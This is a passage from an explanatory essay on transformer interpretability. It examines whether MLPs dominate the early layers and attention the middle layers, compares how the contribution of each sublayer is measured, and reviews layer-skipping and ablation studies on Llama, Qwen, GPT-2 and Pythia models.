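# MLP and attention layers across the depth of a transformer, and what a middle-layer rise in attention means

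## The two parts of a transformer layer, and what counts as their contribution

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current large language models. It reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and learns by predicting the next token (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*). The input passes through a stack of layers with the same structure, 12 in the smallest GPT-2 and 96 in GPT-3, before the model makes its prediction. Each layer has two parts, or sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward network or FFN) transforms each token's vector separately. Researchers often report that attention and MLPs contribute most at different depths, but they disagree about which depths, and much of the disagreement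 arises because they measured different things.

### The layer written out

The model keeps one running vector for each token. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token, and each sublayer adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier sublayers, so a later sublayer can remove something only by adding its negative.

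Most current language models are "pre-norm": a sublayer reads a rescaled copy of the residual stream and adds its output to the unscaled original. Write h for the stream as it enters a layer, a for the attention output and m for the MLP output. The layer then runs as Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) set it out in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*:

a = Attn(Norm(h))

h′ = h + a

m = MLP(Norm(h′))

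next h = h′ + m

Norm brings each token's vector to a standard scale. The MLP reads h′, which already contains what attention added in the same layer. Because Norm rescales only the copy that each part reads, the vectors in the stream can still grow longer from layer to layer.

Several heads work in parallel inside the attention sublayer. For each token i, a head computes an attention weight A(i, j) for every token j it can draw on. The weights sum to 1, and in a text-generating model they cover only token i and the tokens to its left. Elhage and colleagues break the rest into three steps. The head turns each token's vector into a value vector, v(j) = W_V x(j). It then takes the weighted sum of the value vectors, r(i) = Σ A(i, j) v(j), and maps that sum back to the width of the stream, W_O r(i). The sublayer's output is the sum of these results over all heads. The attention weights come from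 a different pair of matrices, which produce a query for token i and a key for each token j. A plot of attention weights therefore shows which tokens a head reads from, but not what information it moves.

The MLP is simpler. It computes W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where σ is a nonlinear function and the matrices are the same at every position. Its only input is x, the vector for one token, so only attention can bring in context. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point, that information moves from one token's residual stream to another's only in the attention sublayers. Elhage and colleagues describe the limiting case, a transformer with no layers, which can learn only which token tends to follow which ("Obama" after "Barack"). If we added a hundred MLPs to that model but no attention, the prediction would still depend only on the current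 token and perhaps its position.

MLPs still use context, because every MLP after the first attention sublayer reads a vector that contains information from other tokens. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual division of labour in suitably loose terms: attention mostly routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts.

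Some models depart from the sequence above. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) describes a layer that runs both sublayers at once on the same input:

next h = h + Attn(Norm(h)) + MLP(Norm(h))

The NeoX team chose the parallel layout for speed, since it had raised throughput by 15% in an earlier codebase, with similar loss curves early in training. They meant both sublayers to share one normalisation, gave them separate ones by mistake, and found in small-scale tests that it made no difference. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a family of models widely used in interpretability research, also adopts the parallel layout. So does GPT-J, where both sublayers read a single normalised copy, as *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) notes. Llama and Gemma run the two sublayers in sequence. In a parallel model, the MLP can't use the output of attention in the same layer,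 which only becomes available to it in the next layer. A mechanism in which attention fetches information and the MLP then processes it therefore fits inside one Llama layer but needs two layers in GPT-J.

### The claim in its two halves

The claim at issue is that MLPs dominate early processing and that attention contributes more in the middle layers (roughly the middle half of the model's depth), where it integrates context.

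*Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024), a study of models that answer questions about images, finds that early MLPs store information and that attention in the middle layers, most of all layers 16–17 in the model LLaVA, carries it to the last token of the question. The paper calls this counter-intuitive, since one would expect the transfer to happen in the layers directly after the storage site. The role of attention is now close to textbook knowledge. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) cites as prior knowledge that early layers encode local and syntactic features, middle layers integrate and retrieve context, and late layers refine the prediction. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) measures this in the 28-layer model Qwen3-0.6B. The fraction of contribution coming from other tokens peaks at about 0.51 in layers 9–18,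 while a "self bias" fraction, which the paper ties to position rather than context, is highest in the early layers at about 0.73.

*Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) reports a more literal version of the claim. It compares the outputs of the two sublayers in three vision-language models on 100 to 200 samples. In PaliGemma2-10B, the MLP outweighs attention on image tokens in the early layers, and attention outweighs the MLP afterwards. On text tokens, attention spikes in layers 25–30, which the paper calls intermediate. The other two models don't show this pattern. In Qwen2-VL-2B (28 layers), attention outweighs the MLP through most of the early and intermediate layers, and the MLP rises sharply in the late layers. In PaliGemma-3B (18 layers), the two are about even until the last layer, where the MLP outweighs attention.

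Whether MLPs outweigh attention in the early layers is independent of whether attention peaks in the middle. Attention's contribution could peak in the middle layers and still be smaller than that of the MLPs there. Reports of these patterns also use verbs such as "store", "carry", "contribute" and "dominate", which rest on measurements of quite different things.

### Ways to measure a contribution

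The simplest measure of a sublayer's contribution is the length of the vector it adds, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. Raw lengths don't compare well across models. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) found the residual stream 4.8 to 20.1 times longer in GPT-J and Pythia than in Llama at the layers it measured. Researchers therefore usually normalize the lengths. Csordás and colleagues divide the length of each output by the length of the stream it joins, which gives a relative contribution of ‖a‖/‖h‖ for attention and ‖m‖/‖h + a‖ for the MLP. Shanbhag and colleagues use "relative" differently, for attention's or the MLP's share of the update that one layer makes, which can be 90% even when the update is very small.

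These measures can move in opposite directions, as an invented example shows. At layer 5 of a model, the residual stream has length 10 and the attention output has length 3, a ratio of 0.30. At layer 20, the lengths are 60 and 6, a ratio of 0.10. The attention output has doubled in length, but its ratio to the residual stream has fallen to a third of its earlier value. If the MLP outputs at those layers have lengths 9 and 4, attention's share of the summed attention and MLP lengths rises from 25% to 60%.

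| Invented figures | Layer 5 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the residual stream | 10 | 60 |
| Length of the attention output | 3 | 6 |
| Relative contribution of attention | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Length of the MLP output | 9 | 4 |
| Attention's share of the layer's update | 25% | 60% |

Anyone with access to this model could publish a rising curve or a falling one without making a single error.

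*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* reports that the stream's average length rose by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in Pythia and 8.8 in Llama over the five layers measured. Csordás and colleagues explain that this growth is expected because each sublayer adds a vector to the stream. Before training, these vectors all have the same expected length, because Norm standardises what the sublayers read, so later sublayers add theirs to a longer stream vector. Training could compensate by enlarging the weights of later layers, but most training recipes include weight decay, which penalises large weights.

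The ratio is the better guide to how an addition affects the next sublayer, which reads a normalised copy of the stream and so responds to how far the addition has turned the stream's direction. If the attention output in the invented example lies at right angles to the stream, it turns the stream by about 17 degrees at layer 5 and by less than 6 at layer 20. The final prediction comes from the complete sum after one last normalisation, which divides every sublayer's addition by the same length. The vector of length 6 therefore counts for twice as much as the vector of length 3, provided that both point equally towards the predicted token and nothing cancels either of them on the way. These are strong assumptions, and length can't show whether they hold. Some researchers also measure the cosine similarity between a sublayer's output and the stream. A value near zero suggests new content,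 a negative value suggests erasure, and a positive value suggests that the output strengthens what is already there.

Other methods measure direct effect on the predicted token. At the end of the stack, an "unembedding" matrix turns the last token's residual stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies that matrix to the stream at an intermediate layer to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. In an illustration from Barez and colleagues, a 12-layer model is given A B C A B, and the correct continuation, C, enters the top 20 candidates at layer 6 and ranks first at the end. The method assumes that the intermediate stream is already in the format the unembedding matrix needs, which it may not be. A variant called the tuned lens fits a correction for each layer. Both lenses show what can be decoded from the stream at a given depth, which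 may differ from what the model goes on to use.

Logit attribution splits the final score instead. The stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, so, with the final normalisation set aside, the logit of a token w is a sum as well. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, write it with one term per sublayer:

logit(w) = Σ m·U(w) + Σ a·U(w) + (embedding)·U(w)

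U(w) is the column of the unembedding matrix for w, and the sums run over all layers. The paper then divides each attention term among the tokens that the attention heads read from. In its opening example, GPT-2 Small gives "has" a logit 3.1 higher than "have" after "A report about the Impressionists", and the full method attributes this difference to "report", the head noun of the subject.

Logit attribution measures each component's direct effect on the prediction, which is computed from the last token's stream. Anything an MLP writes at an earlier token therefore has a direct effect of exactly zero. If an early MLP adds a fact at the word "Paris" and a middle-layer head later carries that fact to the end of the sentence, logit attribution attributes the effect to the head and none of it to the MLP. Used alone, the method can show a middle-layer rise in attention's contribution when the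 heads are moving information that early MLPs added.

Causal methods get around this by changing something inside the model and seeing how the answer changes. Ablation removes a component, or replaces its output with zero or an average. Activation patching copies in an internal state from another run, commonly one on an altered prompt. Barez and colleagues score both by taking a measure of performance, such as the logit of the right answer, and subtracting its value in the changed run from its value in the normal run.

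Activation patching can mean replacing one sublayer's output or replacing the whole residual stream. *Beyond Importance* (2026) replaces only the vector that one sublayer writes and leaves the rest of the stream at that point unchanged. Shanbhag and colleagues overwrote the residual stream itself at layers 15–17 of PaliGemma-3B with states from layers 2–4, which discards everything the layers in between had added at those tokens. A large effect from the second kind of patch can't be attributed specifically to attention or to MLPs.

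Attention knockout blocks attention from chosen tokens to other chosen tokens at chosen layers, while leaving the model's components in place. For example, *What's in the Image?* (2024) masks attention to an image's tokens from a given layer onward, and in another setting masks it in every layer except 20–40. If the mask is applied before the attention weights are normalised, the weights still sum to 1, so blocking some tokens also makes the head give more weight to the remaining tokens.

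A large causal effect is the best evidence of the three that a component matters to an answer. A small effect is weaker evidence that the component doesn't matter, because models often have redundant pathways and another component may compensate when the first is removed.

### What a "spike" can refer to

A sharp rise in attention at some depth may be a rise in any of several quantities, four of which are regularly called a "spike."

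A middle-layer rise in attention may be a concentration of attention weights. A head's weights for a token sum to 1 at every layer, so the total can't rise, but the share that goes to one token can. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) counted how often the first token in the text receives the largest weight, and found that the count generally peaks in the middle layers of its models trained with standard attention. The paper interprets this as a default "no-op" for specialised heads when their speciality isn't needed. A token that draws attention in this way regardless of its meaning is called an attention sink. Such a peak may move very little information, because a head's output depends on each token's value vector as well as its weight. In a made-up example, a weight of 0.9 on a token whose value vector has length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09. A weight of 0.1 on a token whose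 value vector has length 5 contributes a vector of length 0.5, over five times as long, but hardly shows on a heat map of the weights.

The attention output may also be large, meaning that the sublayer adds a long vector to the residual stream. Later computation may or may not depend on that vector.

A spike in causal effect means that removing or blocking attention at that depth makes the model's answer worse. This can happen even when the attention output is a vector of ordinary length, if it points in a direction that later sublayers are sensitive to.

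Finally, the large number may be in the residual stream. A few coordinates can take extreme values on a few tokens, called massive activations, and these need not come from attention, since MLPs write to the same stream. A jump in the stream as a whole need not come from attention either. In PaliGemma-3B, Shanbhag and colleagues saw the total change to text tokens rise sharply at layer 7 of 18. When they split this update into its attention and MLP parts in an appendix, the MLP output spikes at the same layer, to a length of about 100. Yet they interpret the rise as the model querying its text representations over a visual context that has settled, which sounds like attention.

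## How much each sublayer writes: Llama 3.1 70B and other models

Csordás and colleagues measured the vectors that attention adds to the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B, a text model with 80 layers. The length of these vectors relative to the stream drops near the middle layers, which is close to the opposite of what we might expect if attention contributed more there.

### The curves for Llama and Qwen

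Most of their results come from 10 random problems in GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school maths word problems. They chose maths because earlier studies had found it unusually sensitive to removing or reordering layers. They computed the relative contributions of attention and the MLP at every layer. Both contributions stay fairly steady through the first half of the model, drop around the middle, attention more sharply than the MLP, and rise again only in the last few layers.

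A longer stream would lower both ratios, but it can't explain why attention's ratio falls further. The two ratios have nearly the same denominator, ‖h‖ for attention and ‖h + a‖ for the MLP, as long as a is short compared with h. Attention's output must therefore have become shorter relative to the MLP's around the middle, which means its share of the layer's update also falls there.

Ten maths problems are a small sample, and other kinds of text might give different curves. In Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and 405B (126 layers), the second half of the layers also changes the stream much less than the first, apart from the last few layers. In Qwen 3 8B and 14B, the contribution of later layers falls off less than in Llama, especially in the 14B. Qwen 3 32B (64 layers) uses all its layers, and the late ones contribute more than the early ones. Csordás and colleagues describe this as a property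 of whole layers and don't single out attention.

They report no middle-layer rise in attention's relative contribution for any of the six models. Qwen 3 32B comes closest, but its higher attention contributions are in the late layers.

### How a growing stream changes the curves

The residual stream's growth can create or hide a rise in attention, depending on whether we plot the raw length of attention's output or its length relative to the stream. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the stream grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, becoming almost five times as long. If attention's output kept a constant length over those layers, its relative contribution would fall by about 80%. If the output also grew by 4.5% per layer, its relative contribution would stay flat while its raw length rose almost fivefold.

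GPT-2 XL is closer to the second case. Both sublayers' outputs grow roughly in step with the stream, although attention's output falls off at around layer 30. A plot of raw lengths would therefore show attention's output rising steeply into the middle layers, with no comparable rise in its relative contribution.

One likely reason for the growth is that every sublayer reads a normalised copy of the stream. To erase an old feature exactly, a sublayer has to add its negative at the right length, but the normalised copy doesn't contain that length. It is easier to outweigh the old feature by adding a longer vector. The weights in GPT-2 XL give this explanation some support, since the matrices that turn a token's vector into an attention head's output grow with depth at about the same rate as attention's actual output.

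The stream's growth alone predicts a different curve from Llama's. If every sublayer added a vector of length 1 at right angles to the stream, and we ignore the embedding, the stream would have length √n after n additions, and the next relative contribution would be 1/√n. With 160 sublayers, as in Llama 3.1 70B, that gives about 0.16 after 40 sublayers, 0.11 after 80 and 0.08 at the end. This curve falls fastest at the start and has no sudden drop in the middle. Llama's steady first half and sudden drop must therefore come from something the model learned.

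Small contributions don't show that layers are idle, however. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) condenses the similarity between the stream's states at different layers into one number. It is 1 if all layers have equivalent states and equals the number of layers if the states are unrelated. The 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B scores about 1.5, and the same architecture with random weights scores about 1.1. Even if every layer's update were unrelated to all the others, the score would stay below 2, because each state contains everything that earlier layers added. A low score therefore doesn't show that the model barely uses its depth. This comparison concerns the similarity of states, so it doesn't explain the mid-depth drop in Llama's ratios.

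Gahtan and colleagues also found that the first token's vector in Llama 3.1 8B peaks at layer 2, at 310 times the length of other tokens' vectors, an example of massive activations. In a 100-token prompt, one vector 310 times as long as each of the others raises the average length to about four times the typical one. Computing a ratio for each token before averaging limits this distortion at most layers, but at the layer that writes the enormous vector, a single token can still produce a spike in the average.

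### Writing, erasing and strengthening

Csordás and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between each output and the residual stream. They took a value near zero to mean that the layer writes something new, a negative value to mean that it erases what is already there, and a positive value to mean that it strengthens what is already there.

In Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine starts near zero in the first layer, which the paper interprets as gathering context from neighbouring tokens. The cosine is then mostly positive for a while, after which the remaining layers in the first half tend to erase what the stream contains. Around the middle the sign changes sharply, and from there on the layers strengthen what is already in the stream. The relative contribution drops at about the same depth.

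These two observations may be connected. To lengthen the stream by 4.5%, an update at right angles to it must be about 30% as long as the stream. An update with a cosine of −0.2 must be about 56% as long, while one in the stream's direction only has to be 4.5% as long. If the stream kept growing at a steady rate, a switch from erasing to strengthening would by itself make the updates shorter.

Csordás and colleagues describe two limits of the cosine measure. Models probably store many more features than the stream has dimensions, so feature directions overlap and a new feature needn't be at right angles to the old ones. An output can also erase and write at once, and the cosine can then hide the new part. For instance, an output with a component of −3 along the stream and 4 at right angles to it has a cosine of −0.6, which counts as erasing, although the larger component is new.

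Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, repeated the test on 12 Qwen 2.5 models, from 1.5B to 32B parameters, using three datasets. They averaged the cosines for attention, the MLP and the whole layer, and recorded where the average turned from negative to positive. In 35 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset, this sign change comes between 56% and 75% of the way through the model. The exception is Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GSM8K, at 43%.

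They also used the logit lens to find where the model's prediction settles. One marker was the layer where the divergence from the final prediction falls below half its maximum, and the other was the layer where the overlap between the top five tokens and the final top five first exceeds 0.3. The results for the instruction-tuned models on GSM8K show how far apart these markers lie:

| Model | Layers | Cosine turns positive | Divergence halves | Top-five overlap passes 0.3 |
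|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 75% | 82% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 75% | 93% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 69% | 88% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 73% | 92% | 95% |

In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues saw the prediction begin to settle at the same depth as the sign change. In Qwen 2.5, the logit-lens markers come later, though part of the gap depends on the thresholds. Hu and colleagues call the logit-lens measures somewhat unstable, and one model's divergence marker is at 7% of depth on GSM8K but at 75% and 89% on the other two datasets. The "middle" at which a model changes behaviour can therefore be anywhere from halfway to near the end, depending on the model and the marker.

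### Skipping a layer

Neither length nor direction shows whether later layers use what a layer wrote. To find out, Csordás and colleagues ran each prompt twice, once normally and once with one layer skipped, so that the next layer received the stream as it was before the skipped layer. For every later layer, they measured how much its own update changed:

change = ‖normal update − update after the skip‖ / ‖normal update‖

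A change of 0 means that the later layer added exactly what it would have added anyway, and a change of 1 means that the difference is as long as the normal update. The score is the maximum over all tokens and prompts, because some layers might matter only in rare cases. A low score therefore means that even the most affected token in the sample changed little.

In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the second half changes the updates from later layers much less than skipping one in the first half, but it changes the output probabilities about as much. The late layers seem to make important adjustments to the prediction that depend little on one another.

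In a second version of the test, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer at a chosen position in the text and at all earlier positions, then measured changes only at later tokens. Any effect must reach those tokens through attention in a later layer, since only attention moves information between tokens. Skipping a second-half layer has almost no effect on the computations at later tokens, except for some layers at the very top. It also changes later predictions much less than skipping a first-half layer does.

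This result means that attention rarely fetches what second-half layers have written at earlier tokens. The test removes a whole layer at earlier tokens and checks whether anything later depended on what the layer wrote there. It doesn't show that attention in the second half does nothing, because that attention could still fetch information that first-half layers wrote, which is what a middle-layer retrieval step would need.

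Another experiment, which they call residual erasure, narrows this down. They replaced one token's stream vector at one layer with an average vector computed over GSM8K and measured the change in the answer's probabilities. In Llama 3.1 8B, on a basic arithmetic question, all the tokens matter about equally until the middle of the model. After that, erasing one makes little difference, so the answer tokens must already have the information they need. The result is less clear for a two-hop question, which requires combining two facts, but erasure again has little effect in the second half. Llama 3.1 70B behaves the same way, while the Qwen 3 models use more of their layers. Attention in the layers leading up to the middle could therefore matter a great deal for the answer even though its relative contribution doesn't rise there.

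Qwen 3 32B is again an exception. Its early layers seem not to build on what other early layers computed at previous tokens. The model starts integrating across tokens at around layer 40 of 64, and from then on all the earlier computations seem to matter. To locate the transfer, Csordás and colleagues subtracted one layer's contribution from the input of a single later layer, without letting the change spread further. They found one layer that moves most of the features from earlier layers to later tokens at once. Because the effect crosses from one token to another, that layer's attention must be involved. This is the nearest thing in their results to a middle-layer attention spike, and it showed up in the intervention but not in the curves of output length.

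### Does the profile move with the task or the training?

If a model uses more layers for harder problems, the layers where attention matters might shift. Csordás and colleagues looked for such a shift with a "depth score", an average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens. They found none across the difficulty levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, or across questions that need different numbers of facts. Hu and colleagues found much the same depth profile on everyday language, school maths and contest maths. Versions of the Qwen models trained to write long chains of reasoning showed no clear difference either.

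In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) used a more controlled task and partly disagreed. They gave models short family stories that end in a sentence such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", where the next word is the answer. Stories are harder when the model must combine more relations. The models came from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families and had up to 14 billion parameters.

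To follow information between tokens, they changed one relation in a story, for example from "brother" to "father", and ran the changed story. They then replaced the state at a single token and layer with the state from the original story. If copying the state at the changed word restores the original prediction, later tokens still depend on reading that word. If copying the state at the final token restores it, the information has already arrived there. In longer stories, information about a relation generally leaves its word at an earlier layer. It also reaches the final token earlier in longer stories if they are made up only of siblings, but not if the relations are more varied.

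Training can also change which layers mix information between tokens. When Curth and colleagues trained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task, the mixing spread over much more of the models' depth, but the models lost their general language ability. A lighter method that changed only attention weights largely kept this ability in most models and left the mixing in about the same layers. Similarly, small models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on maths used more of their layers to process the answer when they weren't also trained to predict the question. So how idle the second half of a model looks depends partly on what the model was trained to predict.

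Curth and colleagues also repeated the length measurements and found that the first few layers and the final layers contribute much more than those between. Large values at the start are expected because the stream there contains little besides the embedding. In most of the models, the later layers then contribute less and less, and the updates go from nearly perpendicular to the stream in the middle layers to increasingly aligned with it. Phi-1 is the main exception, as its cosine trend appears to be reversed.

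These measurements cover whole layers, so they can't separate attention from the MLP. The plots also leave out the first quarter of the layers and the last layer, because the large values there would make the rest of the curve look flat. Leaving them out makes sense for comparing easy and hard stories, but it would mislead someone looking for a middle-layer peak. The middle layers start at about a quarter of the model's depth, so a curve that has been falling since layer 1 would have its highest plotted point there.

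### Why a long output can have a small effect

All the length measurements treat every direction in the stream as equally important. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, tested that assumption by removing vectors of equal length and comparing the damage. For two neighbouring layers, they isolated the part of the second layer's update that exists only because the first layer ran:

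joint part = g₂(h + g₁(h)) − g₂(h)

Here g₁ and g₂ are the complete updates of the two layers, attention and MLP together. They extended the definition to groups of up to six neighbouring layers, so that a group's joint part contains only what no smaller group within it can explain. They then subtracted the joint part from the stream just after the group's last layer. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same length at the same place.

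Removing the joint part damaged the model's text predictions more than removing a random direction did in all 35 combinations of seven models and five group sizes. In the largest models, at about 7 billion parameters, it did more than 100 times as much damage. A random direction is a weak control, because later layers are probably insensitive to most directions in a space of a thousand or more dimensions. The comparison still shows that a vector's length is a poor guide to what the model loses without it.

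*Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers Through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) examines how MLPs change the mixture of context in a token's vector. An MLP can amplify what attention brought in from one token and weaken what came from another. For each token's vector, the paper estimates how much every input token contributed before and after the MLP. It scores the change as 1 minus the rank correlation between the two sets of contributions, so a score of 0 means the MLP left their order unchanged.

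The MLP alone produced an average change of 0.21 in BERT-base, a model that reads text in both directions, and 0.15 in the small GPT-2. Much of this change then disappeared in two steps. First, the model adds the MLP's output to the existing stream, which was more than twice as long as that output in most layers, so the old mixture dominates the sum.

Normalisation removes more of it. Norm rescales the whole vector and also multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, and these weights tend to be small where the MLP's output has extreme values. Suppose an MLP adds 10 in one coordinate and 1 in another, and the next Norm has weights of 0.05 and 1 for them. Ignoring the overall rescaling, the next sublayer receives 0.5 and 1. The length of the addition has shrunk from about 10 to about 1.1, and the coordinate that was smaller is now the larger of the two.

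The real models depend heavily on a few such coordinates. When Kobayashi and colleagues ignored the 1% of coordinates with the lowest Norm weights, the MLP's average effect on the mixture dropped to 0.09 in BERT, less than half its original value, and to 0.02 in GPT-2, almost zero. They suggest that the MLP and the parts around it do partly redundant work.

Csordás and colleagues compute relative contribution by dividing by the length of the stream, which accounts for the first step of Norm. Their measure leaves out the second step because it uses both vectors before Norm applies its weights. An MLP's relative contribution could therefore stay steady while the next attention sublayer receives little of what the MLP wrote. The size of this effect in Llama 3.1 70B is unknown, because Kobayashi and colleagues tested only small models, and the largest was a version of BERT with a few hundred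 million parameters. They also measured only the mixture of context, which may barely change when an MLP adds a fact about a word.

The cancellation also varies with depth. In GPT-2 it is weaker in the early layers, where the MLPs change the mixture most, but in BERT it is weaker in layers 10 and 11 of 12. The GPT-2 result gives some support to the idea that MLPs have their largest effect early, while the BERT result is evidence against it.

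## Removing, swapping and relocating sublayers

Researchers have tested how much sublayers matter by removing them from trained models and by training new models that lack attention or MLPs in some layers. Both kinds of experiment give little support to the idea that MLPs dominate early processing. In GPT-2, removing the first attention sublayer hurts performance far more than removing any later one, and models trained without MLPs in their first few layers do about as well as ordinary ones.

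### Deleting and swapping whole layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested every layer of four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. They either deleted the layer, so that neither its attention nor its MLP added anything to the residual stream, or swapped it with its neighbour, for instance by running layer 6 before layer 5. They compared the altered model's predictions with its normal ones on a million tokens of text.

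Deleting a layer or swapping two neighbouring layers left the models with 72–95% of their original accuracy in predicting the next token, without retraining. Changes at the two ends of the stack did the most damage. In the middle, swapping two neighbours did less harm than deleting a layer, which suggests that the order of some operations doesn't matter much.

Removing the first layer broke every model, and so did swapping it with the second. The broken models spread their predictions thinly over the whole vocabulary rather than getting stuck on one token. Swapping the last two layers broke some models in the same way, although the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions.

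An earlier test in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) showed an even larger difference between layers. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, almost imperceptibly. Veit and colleagues had found in 2016 that the first layer is also exceptionally important in ResNets, image-recognition networks whose layers likewise add to a running total.

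Lad and colleagues conclude that the first layer is an extension of the embedding rather than a normal layer. It converts the embedding into the format that the rest of the network uses. Without that conversion, every later layer receives vectors unlike any it received in training. They also describe the first layer as a function of the current token alone. This can't be literally true, because its attention sublayer can read the embeddings of earlier tokens.

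If the first layer's main job is conversion, deleting it provides little evidence about the claim. The experiment removes attention and the MLP together, so it can't show which of them does the conversion. Performance could also collapse even if the first layer does little of the model's work, because the later layers depend on its output.

### Attention and MLPs in the four stages

In the 2024 version of the paper, Lad and colleagues did separate the two sublayers. They divided the length of attention's output by the length of the MLP's output at each layer and found that the balance shifted from attention to the MLP in all the models. Attention's output was longest in the first layers. Csordás and colleagues' curves for Llama 3.1 70B at least partly agree, since attention's output also shrinks relative to the MLP's around the middle layers.

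This ratio spikes only in the final layers of the GPT-2 models, where attention suddenly increases relative to the MLP again. Lad and colleagues call the spike a mystery. They speculate, without testing it, that the spike arises because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into token scores, which forces the input and output formats to match and might make attention more important again at the end.

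They also removed attention and MLPs separately in GPT-2 XL (48 layers) and Pythia 1.4B (24 layers). They highlight that removing an MLP changes the output more in the final layers. The 2025 revision leaves out both the ratio and these ablations, but it still lists "attention-heavy computation" as a sign of the first stage of processing and a growing MLP output as a sign of the last.

The paper's main proposal is a set of four stages. In the first, "detokenization", the model joins neighbouring tokens into words and names. For example, one head in the second layer of Pythia 2.8B moves information from the earlier pieces of a four-token word such as "refurbishments" to its final piece. More generally, heads in the early layers give much of their attention weight to the few preceding tokens. This is good evidence that early attention integrates local context. The share of attention given to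 these nearby tokens falls with depth, but this is weaker evidence that attention matters less in later layers, because a head that attends less to nearby tokens may be attending to more distant ones.

The second stage, "feature engineering", covers roughly the layers up to the midpoint, where the claim at issue expects attention to become more important. Lad and colleagues trained a simple classifier, or probe, on each layer's vectors to judge whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Its accuracy peaks in the middle of the model, but ranges only from a little over 50% to a little over 60%. Probing the residual stream also doesn't show whether attention or an MLP put the information there. Lad and colleagues base their account of the MLPs' role at this depth on earlier work that located facts in mid-layer MLPs.

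In the "prediction ensembling" stage, which begins at about the midpoint, the model starts to turn these features into a guess at the next token. The evidence for this stage comes from individual MLP neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the stream when it is active, and multiplying that vector by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens it makes more or less likely. "Prediction neurons", which strongly promote a few tokens, begin to appear around the middle in all 16 models tested. In the last stage, "residual sharpening", they are outnumbered by neurons that suppress particular tokens. The NeurIPS 2025 version of *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* renames this last stage "residual calibration" and presents the scheme as a hypothesis.

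So the scheme puts attention early and MLPs late, which is nearly the reverse of the claim. This is partly because Lad and colleagues examined attention heads to explain the early layers and MLP neurons to explain the late ones. They might have found important early neurons or late heads if they had looked for them. The ratio of output lengths avoids this problem because it covers both sublayers at every depth, but it measures only length.

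The 2024 version also compares how MLP and attention sublayers respond when two layers in GPT-2 XL or Pythia 1.4B are swapped. Lad and colleagues checked whether each sublayer's output still resembled its own normal output or had come to resemble that of the layer it replaced. Before the midpoint, an MLP moved one place earlier produced output closer to the previous MLP's normal output than to its own. After the midpoint, MLPs kept producing their own output wherever they were placed, and it had little in common with their neighbours'. In the second half of Pythia 1.4B, attention became more sensitive to its position, while in GPT-2 XL the attention sublayers became more and more interchangeable.

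If neighbouring MLPs in the first half of the transformer can stand in for one another, deleting just one may have little effect even if they matter a great deal as a group.

### The first attention sublayer

In *First Attentions Last*, Kim, Na and colleagues (2025) removed only attention. They wanted to speed up training on multiple GPUs, which have to exchange data whenever an MLP needs the output of the attention sublayer before it, and they first tested how much each attention output matters. They removed attention from one GPT-2 layer at a time and measured perplexity on four collections of text. Removing it from the first layer raised perplexity far more than removing it from any later layer. They report consistent results from further tests on other kinds of transformer.

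They also measured gradients, which show how strongly the final prediction would respond to a tiny change in each attention output. The first attention output had the largest gradient on all the datasets. Its position alone would explain some of this. The residual stream still has a small norm at that point, so a change of a given size rotates it further, and every later sublayer takes the result as input.

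This is evidence against the second half of the claim, at least if "attention matters more in the middle" means that the attention sublayer that does the most damage when removed should be in the middle. The middle attention sublayers could still matter more together. If ten of them can partly replace each other, each will look dispensable in a test that removes one at a time.

The result is weaker evidence about the first half of the claim, which compares attention with MLPs at the same depth, because Kim and colleagues compared attention sublayers at different depths. The first attention sublayer could be more important than every later one and still matter less than the MLP that follows it.

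A second experiment tested whether an MLP needs the attention output from its own layer. Kim and colleagues cut the connection between the two in every layer of GPT-2 but kept adding the attention output to the stream, where the next layer could use it. The model did much better than one with no attention but lost a good deal of quality. They also found that the MLPs' input vectors are very similar from one layer to the next, although the attention outputs differ widely. Each attention output barely changes the stream, which already holds everything the earlier layers added.

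They then trained models from scratch with a different connection. In their design, called FAL, the MLP reads not the usual Norm(h + a) but

Norm(h) + Norm(a₁)

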